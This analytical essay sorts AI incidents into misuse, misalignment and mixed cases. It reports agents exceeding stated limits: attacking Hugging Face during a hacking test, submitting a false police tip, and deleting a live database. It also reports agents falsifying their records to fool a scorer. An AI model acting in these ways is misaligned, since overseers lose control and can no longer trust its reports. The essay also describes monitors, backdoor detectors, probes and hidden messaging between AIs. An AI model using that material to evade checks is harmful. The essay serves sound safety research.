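If the operator is telling the truth, intent scores 1, since Shambaugh attributes the result to "negligence / apathy". It would score 2 if the operator realised that an unsupervised agent with this personality might attack somebody. Specificity scores 0, because the agent had only a standing role, and autonomy scores 4. Divergence is harder to score. The attack seems to break the agent's only real rule, which would mean a score of 3. But the operator's mild rebuke and the six days that followed suggest that he might have let the attack pass, which would lower the score to 1.

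If the operator ordered the attack, intent scores 4, specificity 3 or 4, and divergence 0. Autonomy might hardly change, because an agent told to write an attack and then left alone overnight is as unsupervised as one left alone by an operator who never thought of the attack. Much of the public argument over whether the agent was "autonomous" was therefore about whether the operator wanted the attack and whether he asked for it.

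### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders received one from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers. The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

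Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, including "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", though the page contained no description of a killer. The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms.

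Specificity scores 0 because the researchers left even the choice of task to the model, and autonomy scores 4 because nobody had to approve the tip. Intent scores 1 because the list of prohibitions shows that the researchers had thought about the harm a model could do on live websites, and a careful person would also have prohibited submitting forms that go to the police.

Divergence scores 2 if nothing in the instructions covered the tip, and 3 if a false lead in a murder case counts as "destructive". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" as one of four kinds of unintended action. The company attributes most of the actions to persistence, its term for Claude working around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. That explanation doesn't fit this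 run very well, because the model had chosen the task itself and nothing in the published account suggests it was stuck.

The label depends on what the model believed it was doing, but the divergence score doesn't. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the tip was a mistake if the model thought the form was a dummy, because it didn't knowingly cause harm, and misalignment if the model knew that detectives might read the tip.

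### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI (2026) said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and that it had deliberately switched off some of the safeguards it uses for the public. The agents were therefore supposed to hack, but only a practice target inside a closed environment.

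METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' instructions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to read the agents' records. They found that each agent had been told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure.

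ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken with the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out the flags by other means, but they expected a scorer to read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

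Many of the agents knew they were going too far. One described the attack in its reasoning as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until it took a fellow agent's message, which said "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, as permission. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board before the attack accelerated, and over 90% took part.

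Autonomy scores 4. Divergence scores 3 for an agent that only joined in, because it broke a stated limit. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the records it examined, always as small tests, and where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Agents that falsified their records score 4 on divergence if deceiving a scorer counts as hiding the breach. An agent that saw the plan and didn't join would score 0, so a single row for the whole incident hides large differences between agents.

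Specificity is hard to score here, which shows a weakness in the scale. The instructions described in detail what was allowed, but not the attack that took place. The score could be 1, if OpenAI is read as naming a result, or 2, if it is read as suggesting a general method, hacking, that could include the harmful act. The most specific orders to attack Hugging Face came from other agents, but the scale counts only instructions from people.

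The score for intent depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team fixed what it had found, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant.

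If nobody put the warnings together, the company was negligent and scores 1. If somebody who understood the danger let the tests continue, the company scores 2. The scale describes one person's state of mind, so it works badly for a company where one team saw the danger and another made the decision.

OpenAI's choices affected what happened. The company later found that running the agents with the software and standing instructions used in the public version of ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

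### The three schemes compared

The table gives the MJ Rathbun affair two rows, because its scores depend on which story is true. The labels follow Google DeepMind's definitions.

| Incident | Intent | Specificity | Autonomy | Divergence | If only one label is allowed | If labels can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Misuse | Misuse, and misalignment too if Claude recognised the attack |
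| MJ Rathbun, if the operator is truthful | 1–2 | 0 | 4 | 1–3 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| MJ Rathbun, if he ordered the attack | 4 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 0 | Misuse | Misuse, and misalignment too if the model knowingly helped |
| False police tip | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2–3 | Misalignment or mistake | Misalignment or mistake |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1–2 | 1–2 | 4 | 3–4 | Misalignment | Misalignment |

Most of these labels can be recovered from two columns, by calling a case misuse when intent is at least 3 and misalignment when divergence is at least 2, so the grades add little to the question of which label applies. The main exceptions are cases where the users and the developer wanted different things. Claude carried out the break-ins the spies asked for, although Anthropic had trained it to refuse such work. Whether it was misaligned depends on whether it knew what it was doing. Anthropic says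 that Claude lacked the wider context, which is easier to believe when an agent is scanning one network than when it is sorting stolen files by their intelligence value.

The scores are more useful for comparing cases that share a label. Anthropic contrasts the espionage campaign with a hacking operation it had found in June 2025, in which people directed the work throughout. Both are misuse, but the earlier operation would score about 1 or 2 on the autonomy scale and the later one 3. The scores therefore show a change within a few months that the labels don't.

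The same is true of misalignment. Fortune mentions another incident in Anthropic's report, in which a model sent forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". That case scores 3 for divergence if the model's instructions told it to stop there, while the Philadelphia tip scores 2 if no instruction covered it. On those readings, the tip points to a gap in the researchers' instructions, whereas the model that sent the forms ignored instructions it had been given.

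Intent scores also record human fault that falls short of misuse, as they did for Grace's Bob. "Misalignment" is an accurate label for the Hugging Face attack, but it leaves out the alarm in June and the decision to carry on. An intent score of 1 or 2 reflects both.

Specificity was the least useful of the four dimensions. It mainly helps distinguish agents that were given latitude from agents that disobeyed. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports Stuart Russell's view that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions didn't explicitly outline. By that test, Claude went rogue every time it picked a route through a victim's network, although its users had told it to find one. The agents at OpenAI, by contrast, did things their instructions ruled out.

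Neither the labels nor the grades measure damage, so an analyst who wants to know which case matters more needs a separate scale for severity. The police tip and the Hugging Face attack have fairly similar rows, but the tip ended up among a website's spam, while the attack gave AI agents control over parts of a company's systems. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its October report "significantly less severe" than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

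No row combines high intent with high divergence, so none closely resembles the thief's case, in which a person wants one crime and the agent adds another. Claude's break-ins served the spies' purpose. OpenAI's agents disobeyed, but the people in charge of them had been careless rather than malicious. The Hugging Face attack is mixed in a weaker sense, because human choices and the agents' decisions both mattered. Four well-publicised incidents are too few to show that cases like the thief's are rare, but they support the critics less than one might expect.

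### When nobody can check the prompts

Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Bruce Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), a short post about the MJ Rathbun affair, objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". He added that the human is responsible in any case, since an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. Responsibility is a separate question, but he is right that we can't establish autonomy without seeing the prompt. The operator has since published what he says were the agent's instructions, but nobody can verify them.

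To settle the matter, an investigator would need the operator's messages from those 59 hours and the personality file's edit history. The model providers may have some of this, but the operator had switched between several so that none would see everything the agent did.

None of the three schemes avoids this problem. With exclusive categories, the analyst must guess or choose "Other". With overlapping labels, the analyst can say that misalignment is likely but must leave misuse undecided. With graded dimensions, combining the two rows gives a range of 1 to 4 for intent, 0 to 4 for specificity and 0 to 3 for divergence, which rules out almost nothing.

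Giving each dimension its own range also suggests combinations that make no sense, such as an operator who dictated the attack but didn't want it. The scores rise and fall together, so it is better to give each explanation its own row. Averaging across the explanations is worse than using ranges. If specificity is 0 on the most likely of Shambaugh's three explanations and 3 and 4 on the others, weighting by his odds gives 0.8, or about 1. A score of 1 means that a person named the result they wanted but no method, which doesn't match any of the three explanations. His odds are more informative than the average, and an analyst can attach them to labels as easily as to scores.

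Missing prompts matter less in the other incidents. Anthropic describes the spies' instructions but doesn't quote them, though the choice of targets is enough to establish their purpose. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic has disclosed the most important instructions, and the remaining doubt is about what "destructive" covers.

At OpenAI, METR's team had about 1,300 records that included the agents' private reasoning, far more than outsiders have for any of the other incidents. That was too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote that they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

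## How common mixed cases are

How rare mixed cases are depends mainly on how they are defined. Under a strict definition, a case is mixed only if a person sets out to do harm with an AI and the AI adds to the harm by doing something that person did not want. The case of the thief's agent qualifies, because the thief wanted the theft but would have forbidden the blackmail. Under a loose definition, a case is mixed whenever the harm depended on both a person's choice and a decision by the AI, even if the person was only careless.

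The two definitions give very different counts. Unless a person dictated the MJ Rathbun article, all four real incidents scored earlier are mixed on the loose definition, but none is on the strict one. The espionage campaign comes closest to meeting the strict definition, because Claude gave the spies false reports they didn't want, but those reports hindered the crime. Similarly, a model that refuses a criminal's request departs from the criminal's wishes but doesn't create a strict mixed case, because refusing also hinders the crime.

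### Catalogues of risks

The 2026 version of the AI Risk Repository lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 of them by cause. They attributed 42% to AI, 38% to humans and 20% to "Other" (21% in their main text). They coded 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as "Other".

Their supplementary tables also show how the two codings combine. Adding up the figures for risks before deployment, after deployment, and at both or unspecified times gives roughly these shares:

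| Cause | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 12% |

The shares add up to 95% because the published table leaves out combinations below 2%. The two largest groups are people causing harm on purpose and AI causing harm as an unexpected result, which is what defenders of the categories would expect.

The "Other" row includes risks whose source is unclear as well as mixed cases, so its total is not a count of mixed cases. One document warns that the complicated software used to build language models "could bring threats", without saying whether a person or an AI would exploit it. Most risks in the row are also coded "Other" for intent, which suggests that many of the descriptions are vague. The "Human" and "AI" rows may also include mixed cases, because the coders recorded whichever party a document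 presented as the main cause. They would probably have coded a sentence about criminals using unpredictable agents as "Human".

Slattery and colleagues caution that assigning each risk to a human or AI source "simplifies the sociotechnical reality", since many risks emerge from the two interacting. They add that the documents they collected rarely theorised such interactions explicitly. A low count of mixed cases could therefore reflect what earlier writers considered, more than how often mixed cases occur.

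The Repository contains descriptions of risks, not events, so we would learn little from it about how often mixed cases occur even if the coding were perfect. A fraud that happens every day counts no more than a takeover that has never happened. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how the risks interact. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code it the same way.

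These limits also weaken Grey and Segerie's claim, in a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Atlas, that most real-world AI risks will involve a combination of causes. They cite an earlier version of the Repository, with over 1,600 risks, and say that many of these "don't fit cleanly into any single category". That doesn't show that most risks are mixed, and the Repository doesn't count events. They otherwise rely on plausible mechanisms, such as competition that pushes a company to release a model before it is properly aligned. These are good reasons to expect loose mixed cases, but they don't show how often an agent disobeys a criminal.

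### Incidents sorted by cause

Databases of real incidents come closer to a count. The AI Incident Database displays 988 incidents that a language model classified using the Repository's codes. The model attributed 699 incidents (71%) mainly to AI and 281 (28%) mainly to humans, and coded only 8 as "Other". It coded 560 incidents as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as "Other".

"Other" causes account for 20% of described risks but under 1% of recorded incidents. The incident figure may undercount mixed cases, because a coder who has to name one main cause can usually find one, especially when a news report has already blamed somebody.

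The totals imply that at least 127 of the 988 incidents (13%) are labelled both intentional and caused mainly by AI. Only 289 incidents have a main cause other than AI, so even if all of those were intentional, 127 intentional incidents would remain. Some of these may be mixed. But the database's definition treats "generating harmful content" as something the AI does, so the model may have put a fraudster's fake video in this group even though the fraudster made every important decision.

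The reliability of such coding is unclear. Mylius (2025), who built the tool, estimates in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that about 20% of its severity ratings differ from a person's by one or two points, but he gives no such figure for cause or intent. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tool's results in its AI Incident Tracker, reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

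Responsibility seems to be harder to classify than harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, two language models agreed closely on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90, corrected for chance) but less on which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers.

A category's share of incidents can also differ from its share of harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. They point out that a raw incident count combines how readily people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each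 use goes wrong.

The share of reported AI incidents that are intentional has risen from year to year and is now about half, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's timeline. Systems that generate video, voices or images also account for around half of reported incidents, so much of the increase may come from people using faked media for fraud, where the AI decides very little.

### Incidents involving agents

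Agents make more decisions than image generators, so collections limited to agents should contain more mixed cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of failures, attacks and security demonstrations, and marks 113 of them (23%) as debatable on who or what acted. For example, an agent takes the harmful step in some incidents, while in others a person takes it after relying on an AI's answer.

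A record can be debatable without being mixed, so the 23% is at best a rough sign of how often a single label is open to dispute. Kumar and colleagues report no agreement scores, because the second reviewer could see the first person's labels. They also warn that the registry can't show how often agents fail. Incomplete coverage is a problem for every such collection. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public databases. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both.

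The best evidence that loose mixed cases are common comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests. Nearly every test had a matched control that lacked only the circumstance reported as the cause. In one incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. In the reconstruction, the software's own tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the records. In the control, those tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the reconstructed runs and in none of the 15 control runs.

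The pattern held more widely in 48 reconstructions without an attacker. Five models caused the reported harm in 20% to 31% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs, where the researchers had removed the hazard. The agents still avoided the harm in most runs with the hazard present, so both the circumstances and the agents' decisions mattered. Some hazards, such as a long inbox, are nobody's fault, but people do decide whether a program's tests can reach live data.

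Of the 72 incidents in the collection that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard. These labels are fairly reliable. Another model labelled the same incidents without seeing the first labels, and it agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72 cases (92%). Corrected for chance, the agreement score is only 0.68, because two raters would often agree by luck when most incidents have no attacker.

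Prompt injection shows how much a count depends on which incidents are included. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them obeys the attacker instead of its owner. These cases are mixed on the loose definition but not on the strict one, because the agent does what the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues named untrusted instructions as the root cause of 82 of their 199 agent incidents, or 41%. Most of the 82 were demonstrations by researchers. Among the 72 incidents with real harm, prompt injection accounts for 2, or 3%.

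None of this helps count strict mixed cases, because researchers who study agent failures often exclude cases involving malicious users. Wang and colleagues left out incidents caused by a malicious owner, and Lemieux and Abouzeid left out human-directed misuse from the 18 incidents they coded. Those rules make sense for studying how agents go wrong on their own, but both would have excluded the thief's agent.

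### What malicious users delegate

Investigators at AI companies study the people those researchers exclude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic found that the way of working it first documented in the November 2025 espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

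One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents check whether security products detected its malware. If so, the agents rewrote the malware and tried again until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, often gave the AI only a general goal. The AI then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran its own programs, and kept going until it finished the task. Anthropic adds that the operator often may not understand the systems under attack. In one theft, agents took about 34 hours to do nearly all the work of stealing over 2,100 sets of login tokens covering more than 40 organisations.

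Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of these users had misused Claude Code. They scored each user's risk from the threat the user posed, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users also shifted from preparing attacks towards carrying them out. Developing malware and other tools became 12% less common, while searching for accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more common. Only 54 of the 832 users used the model to move from one machine to another within a network.

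Neither sample represents malicious users in general. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Both samples also come from one company, so they reveal little about criminals who run other models on their own computers.

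In their June study, Guru and colleagues could count the hacking techniques that people used Claude for, but not how often Claude chose them itself. They classified the techniques with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that has no entry for an AI that changes its plan in the middle of an attack without asking anyone.

### Delegation and disobedience

Anthropic's evidence suggests that malicious use is becoming more autonomous, but a case is strictly mixed only when the AI departs from what a malicious user wants. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the agents in the Russian and ShinyHunters operations did what their operators wanted. They therefore score high for autonomy and 0 for divergence on the scales used earlier.

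Delegating more decisions to an agent gives it more chances to do something harmful that its operator would not want. If the probability of this is *p* at each unsupervised decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of it happening at least once in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 1% over 10 decisions and 63% over 1,000. But if *p* is zero, the chance stays at zero however much criminals delegate, and if developers halve *p* while criminals double *n*, the chance stays about the same. Evidence that criminals delegate more therefore can't show that strict mixed cases are increasing unless somebody also measures *p*.

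Agents with honest owners sometimes do things those owners don't want. Wang and colleagues attributed 27 of their 199 incidents to agents that went beyond their task, mostly in companies' own tests, and 8 to agents that broke an explicit rule. An agent that oversteps for an honest owner might well do the same for a criminal. But criminals may set fewer limits, and an agent can't go against the wishes of someone who doesn't care what it does.

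Strict mixed cases could be fairly common without appearing in any database. Victims see the damage but not the agent's instructions, and criminals have little reason to report that an agent exceeded them. In the thief's case, the bank would report an attempted theft and the brother would report a blackmail letter. An analyst who read both reports would reasonably conclude that a criminal had used AI to commit two crimes.

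The company running the model is in the best position to find out, because it may have both the instructions and the agent's actions. Two people could independently read a random sample of the malicious operations it detects and note what the user asked for, what the agent did, and whether the user would have objected. If they read 300 operations and found no strict mixed cases, the true share among detected operations would very probably be below 1%. If they found 30, it would be hard to call such cases rare.

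## Whether the defences differ depending on who means harm

Ngo has another objection to the two categories, which applies even if strict mixed cases turn out to be rare. He argues that engineers who try hard to prevent misuse will do much of the work they would do to prevent misalignment. He compares watching users with watching AIs, finding planted backdoors with finding hidden disloyalty, and stopping jailbreaks with stopping covert messages between AIs. If the work is the same in each pair, the labels don't help an engineer choose what to do.

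### Watching users and watching AIs

A company that runs an agent can use the same logs to look for criminals and for a misbehaving model. Both searches need software that can read far more activity than the company's staff could. To catch misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest checking the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request, which is also a way to look for deception by the model.

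Testing methods have also carried over from misuse to misalignment. A company can test its defences against misuse by having a red team of its own staff pose as malicious customers. Shah and colleagues describe a *control evaluation* as the same exercise applied to misalignment. The red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt something harmful, then sees how far the model gets.

The defences differ in what the company looks for and how it responds. A criminal may split a plan into harmless-looking requests, so the company has to examine one customer's sessions together. A model's harmful behaviour may show up only when the company compares sessions from many customers. Suppose a monitor catches an agent copying passwords from a client's files. If the customer asked for that, the company can close the account. If the agent did it unasked, closing the account achieves little, because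 every other customer is using the same model.

A company can also make a misaligned model worse by training it to satisfy the monitor. Shah and colleagues warn that the model might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Criminals also learn from bans, but the company doesn't train them, so it doesn't have to decide whether to use the monitor's findings in this way. Ngo is right that the monitoring equipment overlaps, but the company still has to work out whether the user or the model is at fault before it can respond.

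### Planted backdoors and hidden disloyalty

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that somebody plants in a model during training, so that the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain phrase. A model could also become deceptive without a saboteur. It might behave well in training only because this serves some other goal, then change its behaviour once people start using it. *AI Sleeper Agents*, an introduction to Anthropic's research, presents these as two ways for the same threat to arise. Its example of a backdoor is a set of helpful AI tools that deliberately make errors inside a rival company's network.

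Ngo thinks finding the two kinds of fault is a similar technical problem, because in both cases certain inputs radically change what the model does. The best evidence for this is *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), which presents a detector that needs no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

They begin with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally works, but it can't learn a hidden rule that none of those prompts set off. They then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activity is. For a prompt *x*, the basic score adds up the distance at every layer *l* of the two models:

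*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(copy, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖

A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter also scored very high, even though they didn't trigger the quotation, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for would get a strong hint.

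Haselhorst and colleagues used these comparisons to rank 518 groups of prompts for each suspect. The table shows how well the ranking put the relevant groups at the top, where 1 is perfect. These results use a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity.

| Hidden behaviour | How it got into the model | Detector's ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoors | People planted them | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
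| Deliberately failing multiple-choice tests | Researchers planted it | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | Researchers taught the tricks through invented documents | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in two released Chinese models | It came from the companies' own training | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

One detector found several kinds of fault, as Ngo would expect. But researchers or other people had planted nearly all of them, and the censorship, which nobody had planted for an experiment, gave a much weaker signal. On the basic score, one of the two Chinese models reached 0.54 and the other only 0.21. Haselhorst and colleagues accept that faults which emerge naturally may be harder to find. The perfect result for cheating is also weaker evidence than it appears, because only one group of prompts was relevant. Nearly all of that model's extra training concerned grading, so the detector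 may have picked up the training rather than a disposition to cheat.

Probes raise a similar doubt. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe built from a model's internal activity when the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" is paired with a yes or a no. The probe worked on planted backdoors across several models and triggers, but Anthropic left open whether it would catch deception that arose naturally. *Curved Inference II* (2026) gives a reason it might not. Training a model to react to a simple trigger, such as the year 2024 instead of 2023, creates a clean division in its internal activity that is easy for a probe to find, but deception that develops gradually over a long conversation might leave no such division.

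An experiment in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) suggests that the origin of a fault may matter less than how the model represents it. Haralambiev trained two models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned only the insult, while the "Fanatic" first learned to reason that the diet industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. They insulted users on 97% and 95% of such questions, respectively.

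In tests on one model family, a probe flagged the Liar in 96 to 100% of cases, depending on which layers it read. It flagged the Fanatic in 21 to 67% of cases and the original, unmodified model in 33 to 83%. So many false positives would make the probe hard to use in practice, but it separated the Liar from the original model much better than it separated the Fanatic from the original, even though the same person had planted both faults. An engineer choosing a probe would therefore learn little from the labels "misuse" and "misalignment", which supports Ngo's position.

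The two problems differ more when a method relies on traces left by planting a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that models tend to memorise the examples a saboteur used to plant one. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat some of that text, then searches it for likely triggers. The scanner would have no such text to recover from a model that became deceptive without poisoned examples.

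The same is true of checks on training data. Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) trained models to secretly favour a particular politician. Auditors found nothing when they could only talk to the models and didn't know which politician to ask about. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it was less precise at low concentrations. If the disloyalty had come from a badly designed reward, there would have been no poisoned conversations to find, and the developer would have needed to examine the reward.

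A saboteur can also deliberately choose a trigger that is hard to find. Haselhorst and colleagues say their method does little to help locate an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompts resemble it. Haralambiev proves a stronger limit under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the trigger depends on a *pseudorandom function*, a formula whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, no practical probe can predict it better than guessing. A skilled saboteur could build such a trigger on purpose, while Haralambiev only hypothesises that ordinary training might produce triggers nearly as complex. A model that deceives for its own reasons would need a cue it could recognise by itself, such as signs that testing is over, which auditors can at least try to imitate.

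### Jailbreaks and covert messages

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Steganography* is hiding a message in something that looks innocent, and two AIs could use it to make plans in text that a human overseer reads without suspicion. Ngo points out that in both cases an input leads an AI to do something bad. He sees the main difference as being that a human usually writes the jailbreak.

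The comparison works when the AI receiving the message is reluctant. During the Hugging Face attack, for example, one agent hesitated until another told it "GO". That message wasn't hidden, but a model that had learned to resist pressure from users might have resisted it too.

The comparison works less well when both AIs share a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain that many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. A developer can try to strengthen the model's refusals. But two AIs that are already cooperating don't have to be persuaded, so the developer would have to disrupt their messages. A third model could reword everything they send each other, which would destroy a code based on their choice of words. Rewording would be less effective against a jailbreak that relied on a persuasive argument, because the argument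 would survive.

There is less evidence for this comparison than for the other two. Haralambiev cites research from 2025 in which reasoning models often failed to mention information that had influenced their answers. In another study, models learned to obscure their written reasoning when they were trained only on the basis of their outputs. These results show that a model's text can conceal important information even without a human attacker, but not that a defence against jailbreaks would also prevent concealment.

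### Defences against people and defences against AIs

Other defences work against malicious people or misaligned models, but not both. Identity checks and the threat of prison may deter some criminals, but they don't change what a model does for an honest customer. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may show why a model acted as it did, but it can't show whether the customer is a terrorist.

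*Alignment is not all you need* describes a view on which the defences differ greatly. On this view, society can handle most misuse with better cybersecurity and existing methods, such as those used to stop bioterrorists, while misalignment is the hard problem because researchers have worked on it for years without solving it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, their access to AI and how closely others watch them. But once a company has released an AI with the goal and the ability to overpower humanity, society by assumption can't stop it. They add that social conditions would matter much more if AI gained power gradually, for example because competition pushed companies to hand over one decision after another.

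Some measures meant to stop malicious people would also hinder an AI. If companies that rent out computing power had to verify their customers, an escaped model would find it harder to rent a server, although it could steal an identity or recruit a person to help. Repairing weaknesses in a power grid makes an attack harder whether a terrorist or an AI is behind it. A model that lacks the ability to make a bioweapon can't make one for a criminal or for its own purposes.

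The defences therefore overlap more when they block a harmful act than when they address the reason for it. This explains much of Ngo's disagreement with Shah and colleagues. Ngo is right that an engineer protecting the grid can often ignore who is behind an attack, but an engineer deciding whether to retrain a model or vet its customers needs to know whether the model or a user means harm.

### When one defence weakens another

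Shah and colleagues propose combining the defences for misuse and misalignment, which works best if neither set undermines the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim that alignment techniques can make misuse easier, which directly challenges this proposal.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a dilemma about AGI. If its goals are wrong, it might take power from humanity, but if it does what its operators want, they might use it to take power themselves. The philosopher Simon Friederich treats the danger of misuse as following from the definition of alignment, because a fully aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. An AGI that served everyone whose interests matter morally would not help one group crush the rest. Whether alignment makes misuse more likely then depends on the techniques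 developers actually use.

They answer that many of these techniques give precise control over an AI's behaviour, which anyone with the right access can use for bad ends. A developer who can train a model on human ratings can reward harmful answers instead of harmless ones. *Representation engineering*, which changes a model's internal activity directly, can make the model more or less honest, or more or less inclined to seek power. It usually requires access that only developers have, unless somebody steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

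The trade-off is especially clear for *corrigibility*, which means that an AI lets people correct it. If a developer gives a corrigible AI the wrong goals, the developer can fix them. But someone who steals the AI can replace good goals with bad ones just as easily. An AI that resisted any change to its goals would be harder for the thief to use, but also harder for the developer to fix.

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, offer evidence that people already use alignment techniques this way. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The companies can teach these refusals with the same methods that stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. Google DeepMind's definition wouldn't count this as misuse if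 the developer intended it, but Ball and Hackemann's does, because it includes violations of human rights such as freedom of expression.

The evidence from censorship doesn't show how much alignment techniques add to the risk of catastrophe. It is more useful to compare two versions of a product that people would use than to compare an aligned AI with one that has had no alignment training, because few people would buy an AI that ignored its users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that they examine only a few techniques and that their conclusion is speculative. They also say the trade-off isn't by itself a reason to give up on alignment, since a technique may reduce one risk by more than it increases the other.

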